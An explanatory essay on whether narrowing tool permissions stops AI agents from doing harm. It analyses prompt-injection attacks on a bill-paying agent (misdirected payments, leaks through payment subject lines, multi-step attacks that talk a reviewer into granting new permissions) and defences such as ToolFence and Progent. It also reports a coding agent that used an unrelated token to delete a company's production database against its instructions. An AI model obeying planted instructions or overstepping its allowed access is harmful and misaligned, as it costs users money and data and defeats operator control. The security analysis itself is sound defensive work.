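# Does fine-grained permission scoping for AI agents prevent harm, or only narrow which harms are possible?

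## What a permission check does and what it can rule out

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. The tools are ordinary programs that do things like read files, send emails or move money between accounts. Because the agent chooses its own steps, the people who deploy it usually add a permission check, a program between the model and the tools that allows or blocks each call. A permission is a rule that allows a given kind of call.

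Permissions can be broad (the agent may use all the bank's tools) or narrow (the agent may send one payment of at most 100 dollars). Scoping means narrowing them by tool, operation, resource, argument, source of the argument, stage of the task or number of uses. Security engineers have recommended narrow permissions for ordinary software since the 1970s, and people now give the same advice for agents. It is not obvious whether narrowing permissions stops an agent from doing harm or only shortens the list of harms it can do. Answering that requires knowing where the check happens and using a consistent definition of "prevent".

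### The loop and the check

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, documents the loop for developers who build agents on its software. The model receives the user's request along with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. It replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured request that gives a tool's name and arguments, such as "send money" with a recipient and an amount. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, which the model reads before replying again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool calls. Answering a question about which files are in a folder may take two or three passes, while reworking a module of code can take dozens of calls.

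The permission check belongs between the model's reply and its execution, after the model has written a request but before anything outside has changed. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat this moment as the basic unit of authorization, because each attempted access can be checked when it happens instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. They define a tool invocation as any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something, so reading a file needs permission just as sending money does.

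Real permission checks can involve several steps. In Anthropic's software, a call can pass through six: the developer's own hook code, rules that deny, rules that demand confirmation, an overall permission mode, rules that allow, and finally a developer-supplied function that decides any remaining cases. A deny rule holds in every mode. But in the mode that skips approval prompts, an agent whose allow list contains only file reading can still run shell commands and edit files. What an agent may do depends on the whole procedure, so a developer who looks only at the allow list can badly misjudge it.

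### A bill to pay

Suppose a user asks a banking assistant to pay a 100-dollar bill saved in a file. The user gives the amount, but the payee's name and account number are in the file. If the assistant works as intended, it makes one call to read the file and a second to send 100 dollars to the account listed there.

The example adapts a task from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which agents do office, chat, travel and banking tasks while attackers plant text in the data the agents read. In the original task, the file also contains the amount. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) extend that benchmark in *AutoDojo*. They class bill-paying as a task with open parameters, in which the user fixes the action and leaves one or more arguments to outside content. They consider such delegation typical of how people use agents, since users rarely spell out every argument.

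Outside content can also contain a prompt injection, which is text written so that an agent reading it follows it as an instruction. The bill file might contain a new account number for the payee, or an instruction to transfer the whole balance before paying. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that this works because a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, without separating instructions from data. A database engine can keep the two apart, which is why programmers have a proper fix for malicious database queries. He doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix, and advises organisations to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools.

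Ma and colleagues describe attackers as trying to make the agent either call a tool the user never asked for or call a legitimate tool with arguments the attacker chose. The bill is open to both attacks, and a rule that lists only tools can catch only the first.

### Privilege, permission and authority

Least privilege is the principle that a program or user should hold only the permissions its job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975, in a passage reproduced in *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017). They wrote that its main benefit is that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". This is a modest claim, and mainly about accidents rather than attackers. Under least privilege, the banking assistant would have access to one file and the payment tool, but not to email or any other files.

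The word "privilege" is ambiguous, though. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading as opposed to writing. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), distinguish permission, which covers what a program may do to the objects it can access directly, from authority, which covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs. In their example, Bob has no permission to read a password file, but Alice does, and she may talk to Bob. If she sends him copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file. Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether "least privilege" means least permission or least authority, and they consider the difference enormous.

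Replying to Nicol (2026) in the mailing-list thread *Permity*, Alan Karp gave an everyday example. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a home page, but anyone who visits the page sees the contents because the server reads the file and displays it. Someone who looked only at permissions would wrongly conclude that the file is a safe place for secrets.

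Agent software has the same gap. Anthropic warns that a rule against edits in a directory stops the agent's file tools and some shell commands from writing there, but a script that the agent runs can still write to the files. An agent with permission to run scripts can therefore still change files there unless the operating system blocks those writes.

So the check acts on permissions, but harm comes from authority. It is not possible in general to predict everything a program will become able to do. But Miller and Shapiro point out that a cautious bound can still reliably rule out some abilities, leaving the rest as "maybe". Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions of permission and authority, with several kinds of bound, in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016). A much simpler model is enough to make the question about agents precise.

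### When a policy prevents a harm

Let P be the policy that the check enforces. Given the calls made so far and a proposed call, P returns "allow" or "block". Permission determines Reach(P), the set of all sequences of tool calls in which P allows every call. H is the set of harmful sequences. It accounts for authority because each sequence is judged by all its effects, including those that pass through other programs and people.

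A harm such as "a stranger receives the user's money" can usually come about through many sequences. P prevents the harm, in the strict sense of reliably ruling it out, if every one of those sequences lies outside Reach(P). If P blocks only some of them, the harm is still possible, though the agent may never carry out the sequences that remain.

A policy that blocks everything would prevent every harm that an action can cause, but nobody would deploy it, so the policy to examine is the smallest P that still lets the task be done. Residual harm is the overlap of H with Reach(P). If the overlap is empty, scoping prevents harm. Otherwise, it only narrows which harms are possible, at least for that task.

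The smallest policy that still lets an assistant do its job depends partly on what the rules can express. If rules can mention tools but not arguments, the assistant needs permission to send any amount to anyone. Miller and Shapiro make a similar point with two Unix commands that can both copy a file but need very different amounts of authority. The command "cp" receives two file names as text, so it needs access to every file that the user might name. The command "cat", with its input and output redirected, receives two files already opened and could do the job with access to nothing else.

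What a permission check can rule out also depends on what the policy's author knows when writing the policy. An author who knew the right account number could allow only the honest run. But the user relied on the file to supply that number. The sequence "read the file, send 100 dollars to account X" completes the task if X belongs to the real payee and does harm if an attacker wrote X into the file. Because the calls have the same form in both cases, a check that examines only the calls, without independent information about the correct payee, has to allow both or neither.

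Whether a harm is possible is one matter, and how much it should worry anyone is another. For the latter, let p(s | P) be the probability that the agent carries out the harmful sequence s when policy P is in force, and let L(s) be the loss if it does:

Expected harm under P = Σ p(s | P) × L(s), summed over every s in both H and Reach(P).

The condition "given P" matters because tightening a policy shrinks Reach(P) and removes terms from the sum, but may increase the terms that remain. When a call is blocked, the agent gets a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Attackers also look for other routes when one is blocked.

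Displacement can make a strictly tighter policy more harmful. Suppose, with invented figures, that under a loose policy attackers get the assistant to email out the user's home address in 2% of runs, at a loss of $20 each time, and to misdirect a $100 payment in 0.5% of runs. Expected harm is $0.40 plus $0.50, or $0.90 a run. Removing the email tool should reduce it to $0.50. But if the attackers who relied on email target the payment instead and succeed as often, misdirected payments rise to 2.5% of runs and expected harm rises to $2.50, nearly triple the original figure. This can happen only if attackers had previously favoured the route that cost the victim less, perhaps because it was less noticeable. Displacement probably cancels only part of the gain in most cases.

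Ma and colleagues tested adaptive attacks by having a language model rewrite the injected text over six rounds, guided only by whether each version succeeded. PIGuard, a filter that screens what the agent reads, had stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Such a filter lowers p(s | P) for the attacks it recognises but does not change Reach(P). Five defences had held the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that model, and rewriting raised the rate against all of them except Progent, which confines tool calls to a policy derived from the user's request. Even against Progent, 7.7% of attacks succeeded, and across the models tested it reduced utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, by up to 7 percentage points. Still, the comparison favours the strict sense of "prevent", because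 rewording an injection does not move a sequence into Reach(P) unless the attacker can also influence how the system writes P.

### The bill under a payments-only permission

A rule that permits the assistant only to read the bill file and send payments does not limit a payment's recipient, amount or subject line.

| Possible harm | Under the payments-only permission | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant emails the user's bank statements to a stranger | Ruled out | It may not call the email tool |
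| It changes the address registered on the account | Ruled out | It may not edit account details |
| It deletes the user's files | Ruled out | It may read one file and alter none |
| The 100 dollars go to an attacker's account | Left | The tool is the right one and the recipient is wrong |
| A much larger sum leaves the account | Left | The rule sets no limit on the amount |
| Private details leave in the payment's subject line | Left | The subject is free text |

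The entries marked "ruled out" assume that the payment service does none of these things itself when a payment arrives. Whether that is true depends on how the service behaves, which the permission does not determine.

Overpayment is not residual harm in the strict sense. Because the user stated the amount, a rule allowing a single payment of at most 100 dollars would prevent overpayment and still let the agent pay the bill. That rule would still allow a payment to the wrong recipient. It would also allow a wrong subject line, if the payee needs a reference number from the bill to match the payment.

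*AgentDojo*'s banking tasks include an attack that leaks information through a payment's subject line. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces one run with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, in which the user asked how much a New Year's gift had cost. The list of past transactions contained a planted instruction, and the agent sent 10.99 to an unknown account with the subject "Spotify Premium", which gave away both money and the name of a service the user subscribes to. The agent also completed the user's task, so the user might have noticed nothing. Least privilege would have stopped this run, since answering a question about past spending requires no permission to pay. If the task had been to pay a bill, the agent would have needed that permission, and the check would not have blocked the same instruction.

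Debenedetti and colleagues counted how often this happens across their benchmark. They had the model choose its tools before it read any untrusted data, then held it to that choice. Attack success on GPT-4o fell to 7.5%, from roughly 46% for the same style of attack with no defence. Most of the benefit came from tasks that only read data, paired with attacks that needed to write. But in 17% of the 629 test cases, the tools the task required were also sufficient for the attack, so rules that only restrict which tools an agent can use could not rule it out. That share depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks, and would presumably be larger for an agent that mainly pays, sends and edits.

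The table omits one more harm because no permission could affect it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a run of the bill-paying task in which the planted text had overwritten the payment details, so the agent could not complete the payment. The bill stays unpaid and the user may owe a late fee. A run that stops early, or never starts, is in Reach(P) for every P, because a check can block a call but cannot make one happen.

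## How much each finer level of permission blocks

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and payments. The date comes from the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page, and the fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was Cursor, a programming assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in the staging environment, the copy of the system that developers use for testing, it found a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

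To do that, the agent needed an API token, a secret string that a program sends with its requests to prove what it may do. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where customers reach a service, but it carried full rights over the account. One call deleted the production volume and its backups in nine seconds. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the missing data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

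### Which limit would have stopped the deletion

Crane wrote that Railway tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was effectively all-powerful. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's reply by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, disputes part of this. Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace or a single project, and a project token could cover just one environment. The PocketOS token was the broadest type, which reaches everything in the account. Abdelwahab conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

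A token for the staging environment alone should have failed against production. It would also have been useless for its purpose if, as seems likely, the domains Crane wanted to manage belonged to the live service, because managing them would require access to production. As of December 2026, Railway's *Public API* page lists tokens for an account, a workspace or one environment of a project, but none for a single kind of operation such as managing domains. Outside apps can instead ask the user for a role, such as viewer or member, in selected projects, according to Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* page. An app with a member's role can do whatever a member can do, so this option doesn't limit the app to one kind of operation either.

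So the narrowest available token that could do the job might still have deleted the production volume. A Railway volume can have a separate instance in each environment, but the delete call in Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* applies to the whole volume, so it is unclear whether a token tied to one environment could make that call. Restricting the token by operation, so that it could only add and remove domains, would certainly have prevented the deletion.

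PocketOS could also have prevented the deletion by restricting which files the agent could read. The agent could read files all over the machine and run commands that reached the internet, so it could do anything that a token on the disk allowed. Limiting it to the staging project's files would have kept the domain token out of its reach, however broad the token's permissions were. The agent's written instructions forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested, but no program enforced them, so they did not block the deletion.

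Railway's own fix was to delay deletions instead. Its dashboard had long kept deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind, but deletions through the API were immediate and final. Another customer had lost a volume that way on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, and a Railway employee confirmed in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. Railway extended the window to the API with *Changelog #0288* (2026) and also began to delay the deletion of backups.

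This change leaves permissions as they were. The same token can still make the same call, and the service still goes down when the volume disappears. The delay reduces expected harm by cutting the loss L(s) for any deletion that somebody notices within two days. This helps a lot in an accident like this one, which Crane noticed almost at once, and much less when nobody looks at the volume until the end of the month.

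A correctly scoped agent could still have caused trouble. With a domains-only token, it could have removed the live web addresses and cut the rental firms off from their bookings, though the data would have survived. With a staging-only token, it could have deleted the staging database, which is apparently what it was trying to do. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused the call. Neither limit would help with an agent whose job is to replace old production volumes, because it needs permission to delete them.

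### From the tool to the number of uses

A coarse limit on the operation would have been enough to block the PocketOS deletion. Paying a bill requires finer limits. In the running example, per-tool permissions let the banking assistant read the bill file and send payments, but don't restrict the payments it sends.

The next level limits which operations a tool may perform and on which resources. Tools often bundle several operations. A banking tool, for example, might make single payments, set up standing orders and cancel either. Allowing only single payments stops an attacker from turning a 100-dollar bill into a monthly transfer. A resource limit might let money leave only the current account, which protects the savings account. Even with both limits, the assistant can still send any sum in the current account to anyone.

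A limit on argument values can fix the amount at the 100 dollars the user named. It cannot fix the recipient in the same way, because the account number comes from the file, not the user.

The check can specify where the account number must come from, which requires provenance, a record of where each value originated. The rule is then that the recipient must be the account number in the bill file. Suppose the assistant also looks through recent transactions, and one of them contains planted text with a "corrected" account for the payee. A payment to that account uses the right tool and the right amount, but the check blocks it because the account number didn't come from the bill file. The rule has to name that particular file, since a rule that accepted anything the file-reading tool returned would accept an account number from any file the assistant opened. Even a precise rule fails if the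 attacker has altered the bill itself, but it limits the places where an attacker can change the payee to that one document, rather than everything the assistant reads.

Limits by stage allow a call only at a certain point in the task. They add little in the bill example, because the assistant has to read the file before it can take the account number from it. They matter more in jobs with a dangerous step in the middle. An agent that moves a database to a new server should be able to delete the old copy only after it has checked the new one. Making the same call earlier could lose the data, and a limit on the call's arguments can't prevent that without also blocking the later deletion.

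Finally, the check can limit how many times the agent takes an action. With only a cap of 100 dollars per payment, the agent can still empty the account in steps of 100. It can also pay twice by accident, if a payment request times out and it tries again even though the first request went through. Railway warns developers of the same problem on its own service, where repeating a change that has already run may duplicate it. A limit of one payment prevents both problems, provided the check also counts payments whose outcome is unknown.

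With every level in place, the assistant can make one payment of 100 dollars to the account in the bill. An attacker can still misdirect that payment, so scoping has not strictly prevented the harm. But the most an attacker can steal in a run is now 100 dollars, instead of the whole balance under the payments-only permission. Levels that don't remove a harm may still limit its size. There is no such limit on the harm from information leaked in the payment's free-text subject line, because the information's value doesn't depend on the amount paid.

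### How ToolFence checks a call

Most discussions of fine-grained permissions only describe a design. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) builds a system that applies most of these limits together and measures what happens as each one is added. The paper's opening example is the same 100-dollar bill.

Before the agent starts, a separate language model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. It sees only the request and a vetted description of the tools, so planted text cannot reach it at this point. Each permission names a tool, an operation, a type of effect (such as reading, communicating or moving money), the stage at which the call may happen and the number of times it may happen. Each argument gets one of three rules:

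- A *fixed* argument must equal a value in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- A *derived* argument must appear in the result of a particular earlier call, and if that call has not happened the check blocks the new one.
- A *free* argument is up to the agent.

An ordinary program, with no language model in it, then checks every call. It keeps track of the current stage, the unused permissions and the data that tools have returned. The formal model is a guarded coloured Petri net, a kind of diagram in which tokens sit in places and a step can occur only when the right tokens are present. In simpler notation, a call c goes ahead under a permission γ only if

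StageOK(γ) and ToolEffectOK(c, γ) and ArgumentsOK(c, γ, data) and uses left(γ) > 0.

Data from tools can supply the value of a derived argument but can never create a permission. If the user authorised a payment to BillPay and planted text names Mallory as the recipient, the program blocks the payment to Mallory because the recipient is wrong, even though the tool, amount and stage are right. The program reserves one use of the permission before it sends the call and releases it only after confirmation that the call had no effect, so a payment that timed out cannot go through twice.

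Free arguments are a weak spot in this design. The person or program that describes the tools has to mark which arguments are sensitive. For a payment, the obvious ones are the recipient and the amount. If the subject line is left free, the agent can write anything there, including the user's private details.

A permission list written in advance will sometimes lack a step the task needs. When the agent proposes a call that no permission covers, ToolFence sends the proposal to a second model, which can approve a new permission. The agent must then propose the call again, and the program checks it like any other.

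### What each level blocked

To compare the levels, Li and colleagues collected calls that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, proposed while under attack. Some came from the banking tasks of AgentDojo, with each of 16 user tasks paired with each of nine attacks. The others came from 40 cases in Agent Security Bench (ASB) where an attacker had planted instructions in the agent's long-term memory. The researchers added matching legitimate calls and two kinds of violation they constructed themselves: using a permission at the wrong stage, and using it again after it had run out. They labelled 285 of the resulting 551 calls unauthorized, 227 legitimate and 39 plain model errors.

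The percentages below are the shares of unauthorized calls that each set of limits let through. The last column is the number of calls each new level blocked across both benchmarks.

| Limits in force | AgentDojo Banking | ASB | Newly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool only | 89.29% | 89.05% | 31 |
| Plus source of arguments | 84.52% | 79.60% | 23 |
| Plus stage of the task | 45.24% | 39.80% | 113 |
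| Plus number of uses | 5.95% | 0.00% | 113 |

"Source of arguments" here covers both fixed and derived values. In the table, limits on stage and repetition account for almost all the blocking, while checking arguments appears to add almost nothing. This surprising pattern mostly reflects how the test set was put together.

The two large drops are equal, at 113 calls each. Worked out from the percentages, each drop is 33 of the 84 unauthorized calls on AgentDojo Banking and 80 of the 201 on ASB. This pattern would be expected if each call in a set had been turned into one wrong-stage version and one repeated version. If all 226 are constructed cases, only 59 unauthorized calls came from the attacks themselves. Tool limits blocked 31 of those and argument limits another 23, which leaves five. The share let through would then be 47% with tool limits alone and 8% with argument limits added,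 and the last two levels would have blocked nothing further.

That recount depends on an assumption about which calls were of which kind, and it does not show that the last two levels are useless. A limit on repetition blocks repeated calls almost by definition, and the test confirms that ToolFence's limit works. A constructed test set can't show how often agents in real use repeat a payment or delete something too early. The attacks in these benchmarks seldom depend on either.

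Li and colleagues' own ablation, which removed one component at a time from the full system, supports the recount. It used Llama 3.3-70B, a larger open model, with ASB attacks planted both in tool results and in memory. Without any defence, 45.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.1% under the full ToolFence. Removing only the argument checks raised attack success to 24.0%. So the limits on tool, stage and repetition, together with the review of new permissions, blocked about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the argument checks blocked most of the rest. The argument checks barely affected the share of tasks completed under attack, which was 44.3% with them and 45.0% without.

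How much argument limits matter depends on what the agent is for. Li and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 629 pairs of task and attack by the tools each one needs. In 524 pairs, the attack needs a tool that the task does not, so a well-chosen tool limit can block it. In 85, the attack reuses the task's own tools and changes an argument such as the recipient. The other 20 involve no comparable tool call. Together, the 85 and the 20 make up 17% of the total, the same share that Debenedetti and colleagues found tool limits could not rule out. Those 85 pairs account for 29% of the pairs in banking, 18% in workplace chat, 8% in office work and 4% in travel, so a tool list misses a much larger share of attacks on an assistant that pays bills than it does on average across the benchmark.

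In the comparison of levels, tighter limits hardly interfered with legitimate work. ToolFence admitted all 227 legitimate calls at every level, though some of those calls had been built to match the permissions. In AgentDojo Banking, agents completed 41.67% of the tasks with no attack when only tool limits applied, and 39.58% when all four levels did.

In the ablation, removing the reviewer that can add missing permissions cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% that the agent completed with no defence. The attack success rate barely changed, from 5.1% to 4.8%. An initial list of permissions evidently leaves out many steps that tasks turn out to need.

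On AgentDojo as a whole, the full system cut attack success from 21.2% to zero with Qwen3-max, a large model from Alibaba, while the completion rate on tasks without attacks fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. No attack succeeded on the other three models either. Two rival defences also reached zero on all four models, which makes the result less impressive. One of them, CaMeL, tracks the origin of every value and took about 13 times as long as an undefended agent, compared with 1.63 times for ToolFence. The attacks also followed six fixed patterns, which can make a defence look stronger than it is, as Ma and colleagues' rewritten attacks showed.

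More attacks still succeeded on other benchmarks. On MCPTox, where the attacker hides instructions in tool descriptions, attack success on Qwen3-max fell from 38.1% to 6.1%. On ASB, it fell from 40.2% to 4.2%.

### Attacks that satisfy every limit

The five unauthorized calls that got through all four levels came from a single AgentDojo task, in which the user's request gives the attacker's account number and says it belongs to a new landlord. Every limit is derived from that request, so a payment to the attacker meets all of them. It uses the right tool, goes to an account the user provided, happens at the correct stage and is the first payment.

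Li and colleagues call this an intrinsic limitation of checking where values come from, and they seem right. A record of origins can establish that the user supplied a number but not how the user got it, and people do pay fraudsters who write to them posing as a landlord or a supplier. To catch this payment, the check would need information from outside the request, such as the name the bank holds for the account. The problem also has little to do with agents, because a user who believed the same story and made the transfer by hand would lose the same money.

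Long, multi-step attacks succeeded far more often. In the AgentLAB benchmark, the attacker spreads planted text over several records, such as emails, calendar entries, search results and shared files. Each piece makes the next step look reasonable, and the agent can make the harmful call only after a series of legitimate ones. On Qwen3-max, 76.3% of these attacks succeeded without a defence and 29.4% succeeded with ToolFence. With ToolFence, 38.3% succeeded on Llama 3.3-70B and 20.1% on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model.

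Every other defence in the comparison did worse than ToolFence, but ToolFence still let through more than one in four attacks on Qwen3-max. An attacker who could practise against ToolFence itself would probably succeed more often, because AgentLAB optimised the planted text against a different model and then froze it, and Li and colleagues replayed it unchanged. ToolFence's advantage over coarse limits was also not always large. A filter that restricted the agent to tools relevant to the task let through 40.4% of attacks on Qwen3-max and 45.4% on Llama 3.3-70B, though it also prevented the agent from finishing many more of its legitimate tasks.

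Li and colleagues give two explanations. One is that the attacker adds false options to records the task legitimately uses. If a user asks the agent to pay whichever supplier the project notes recommend, and the attacker can write in those notes, the recommended account still comes from the right source at the right stage. The permission leaves the agent a choice, which the attacker influences.

The other explanation is that the reviewing model may approve a new permission that is too broad, because planted text spread over several records can make a harmful action look like a necessary step in the work. In the bill example, an attacker might plant a few messages indicating that the payee now requires customers to register a new account before paying. The agent requests permission to register one, and the reviewer approves it because it appears to serve the payment. Reach(P) now includes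 a call that it previously excluded. The attacker has succeeded by getting the policy changed, even though the program that checks calls has worked correctly throughout.

This makes the reviewer both useful and dangerous, and the published tests do not show whether its benefits outweigh its risks. On ASB, agents completed far fewer tasks without the reviewer, while attacks succeeded at almost the same rate. Li and colleagues did not repeat that ablation on AgentLAB, where attackers have several steps to make a new permission seem justified, so it is unknown how many of the successful long attacks depended on a new permission.

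## Working out which permissions a task needs

ToolFence's reviewing model fills gaps in the permission list written before the agent starts. Drafting the list more carefully would close only some of those gaps. Many requests don't determine which calls the agent will need, because the missing details are in a file, message or search result it hasn't opened yet. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to derive every permitted call from the wording of the request alone. Of the 95 tasks they took from AgentDojo, 29 did not contain enough information to do this. Some pointed to a file or a web page, and others left out a value, such as the time of a calendar reminder.

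Even a fully understood task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. Suppose a user wants an agent to tell Bob that a meeting has moved. Permission to email him is enough, and so is permission to message him on Slack, but neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that ToolPrivBench, a benchmark for agents that pick needlessly powerful tools, excludes scenarios in which it is unclear which tool has less privilege.

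A developer also can't find the minimum permissions a task needs by watching which tools an agent chooses. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the 11 agents picked a more powerful one more than 30% of the time.

### A to-do list in Alice's email

One approach is to start with a narrow policy and revise it as results come in. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At the start, the request justifies only a search for that email. The table shows how the policy changes after that.

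| Policy | New information | What the agent may do | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | The request alone | Search for the email by Alice's address and its subject line | Starting policy |
| P2 | The list: summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack | Also read recent emails, look up the user's Slack details and send Slack messages | Expansion |
| P3 | The user's Slack handle, "alice" | The same, but send Slack messages only to "alice" | Narrowing |
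| P4 | Twenty recent emails, one with a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider | The same as under P3 | None |

The agent follows the planted instruction and tries to email the inbox to the outsider. No rule in P4 allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error message. The agent then posts the summary to Slack and finishes the job.

In Progent, a language model writes the first policy, seeing only the request and the list of tools. After each tool call, a model judges, without seeing the result, whether the call could justify updating the policy. If so, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy. Reading the result exposes the process to planted text, so Progent checks each proposal with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true.

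Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. An update from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and otherwise it is an expansion. For each tool, the solver checks whether P′ allows any call that P does not. P2 allows the agent to read recent emails, which P1 did not, so the first update is an expansion. P3 adds nothing, because P2 already allowed messages to "alice" along with everyone else. An update that removed ten permissions and added one would still be an expansion.

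A change that narrows permissions takes effect automatically, but one that expands them needs approval from a person or a fixed rule. If the planted instruction had led the model to propose permission to send email, the solver would have classified that as an expansion, and the approver could have refused it.

### What monotonic confinement promises

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement. Between one approved expansion and the next, each policy allows no more than the one before:

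A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

This holds however badly the model behaves, because the solver's answer doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Planted text therefore can't add a permission unless the approver agrees.

The solver can't distinguish a good expansion of permissions from a bad one. The permission to post on Slack came from text in an email, and a permission to forward the inbox would have too. The difference is that the user pointed the agent to Alice's list but never asked it to follow instructions in the other emails. Comparing two sets of calls doesn't reveal this difference, so the approver has to decide and may get it wrong.

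An approved expansion can also be too broad. P2 lets the agent send Slack messages to anyone, and the restriction to "alice" comes only after the agent has looked up the handle. If the agent had read the inbox before that restriction, a planted instruction to send the inbox's contents to an attacker on Slack would have passed the check.

Narrowing has a weakness too, though Shi and colleagues treat it as safe because it only removes permissions. If planted text gave a false Slack handle, the model could propose restricting messages to the attacker's handle. This restriction would take effect automatically because it allows only a subset of what P2 allows. The agent would gain no new permission, but the policy would block messages to the intended recipient and still allow them to the attacker.

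The final policy fixes the recipient of the Slack message but doesn't restrict its body, since nobody can write out the summary before the agent has read the emails. The message goes to the user's own account, so the worst outcome is probably a misleading summary or a malicious link. If the to-do list had asked for the summary in a shared channel, the same kind of rule would have let private details from any of the 20 emails leak. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the least privilege the task needs, or attacks that only alter the agent's text.

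The permissions also remain in place after the agent no longer needs them. After posting the summary, the agent is still allowed to search the mailbox and send "alice" more messages. Progent's rules cover tool names and arguments but not the number of calls, although a later update could remove a rule. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call from maintaining least privilege throughout a task, and the policy for Alice's list does only the first.

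### How Progent performed

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, which both acted as the agent and wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, 70.3% succeeded without it and 3.9% with it. Utility changed little on either benchmark. In these runs the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore didn't contribute to the headline results, which measure how well the model wrote policies and resisted planted text.

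In other AgentDojo tests, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when the starting policy was never updated. With updates on and expansions approved automatically, that rate fell to 1.0% and the agent completed more tasks. Denying expansions automatically brought attack success slightly lower still. No attack succeeded when a person with strong security awareness reviewed the first policy and every expansion. That reviewer refused to add malicious addresses to the list of allowed recipients, which assumes the reviewer could recognise them.

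The first policy, written before the agent had read anything, therefore granted most of the permissions the tasks needed. This suggests that few of the benchmark's tasks resemble Alice's list, where the starting policy permits only a search. A standing rule also helped by letting the agent use harmless-looking, read-only tools in every task. With that rule and automatic denial, an agent working on Alice's list could read the emails and look up the Slack handle, but could not post the summary. ToolFence lost much more utility on ASB when Li and colleagues removed its ability to grant permissions during a task.

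Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. The standing rule probably kept that number down by letting the agent use reading tools without asking. Updates that leave the policy unchanged also count as narrowings, which may inflate the other 94%. The 6% is a share of updates, not a measure of how many questions a user would face in each task.

Shi and colleagues' attack figures look better because they exclude two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel. They left these out because such attacks need no permission beyond the task's own. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules reduced attack success there to zero, but whoever wrote them needed to know which tools to trust.

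The researchers also planted text aimed at the policy updates, including a reminder to permit whatever tools the attack required. Even with automatic approval, these attacks succeeded only slightly more often. The rewritten attacks by Ma and colleagues had a higher success rate, 7.7%, but on a smaller model.

### Permissions derived from the request

Sharma and colleagues avoid updates altogether. Their system, PAuth, replaces the permissions that websites grant through OAuth, the standard that lets an app act on a user's account without the password. An OAuth permission typically covers a kind of operation, such as making transfers. It can't be limited to "a quarter of my Citi balance", because the amount is unknown until Citi reports the balance.

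PAuth takes the user's signed request and descriptions of the available tools. Each service involved has its own language model translate the request into a short program. An ordinary program then extracts a rule for each call the service should expect. If the user asks to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account, the rule at Chase requires Citi as the recipient and a quarter of the balance as the amount. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't invent one. If the balance is 400 dollars, Chase accepts a payment of 100 dollars to Citi and stops one of 101 dollars.

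The researchers built 634 calls that departed from the user's request by changing an amount or recipient, using an unrelated tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all of them, but the service then asks the user to approve the call, so the protection still depends on the user's answer. PAuth let through 71 of 100 legitimate tasks as originally worded, and all 100 once the researchers had reworded them to include every detail.

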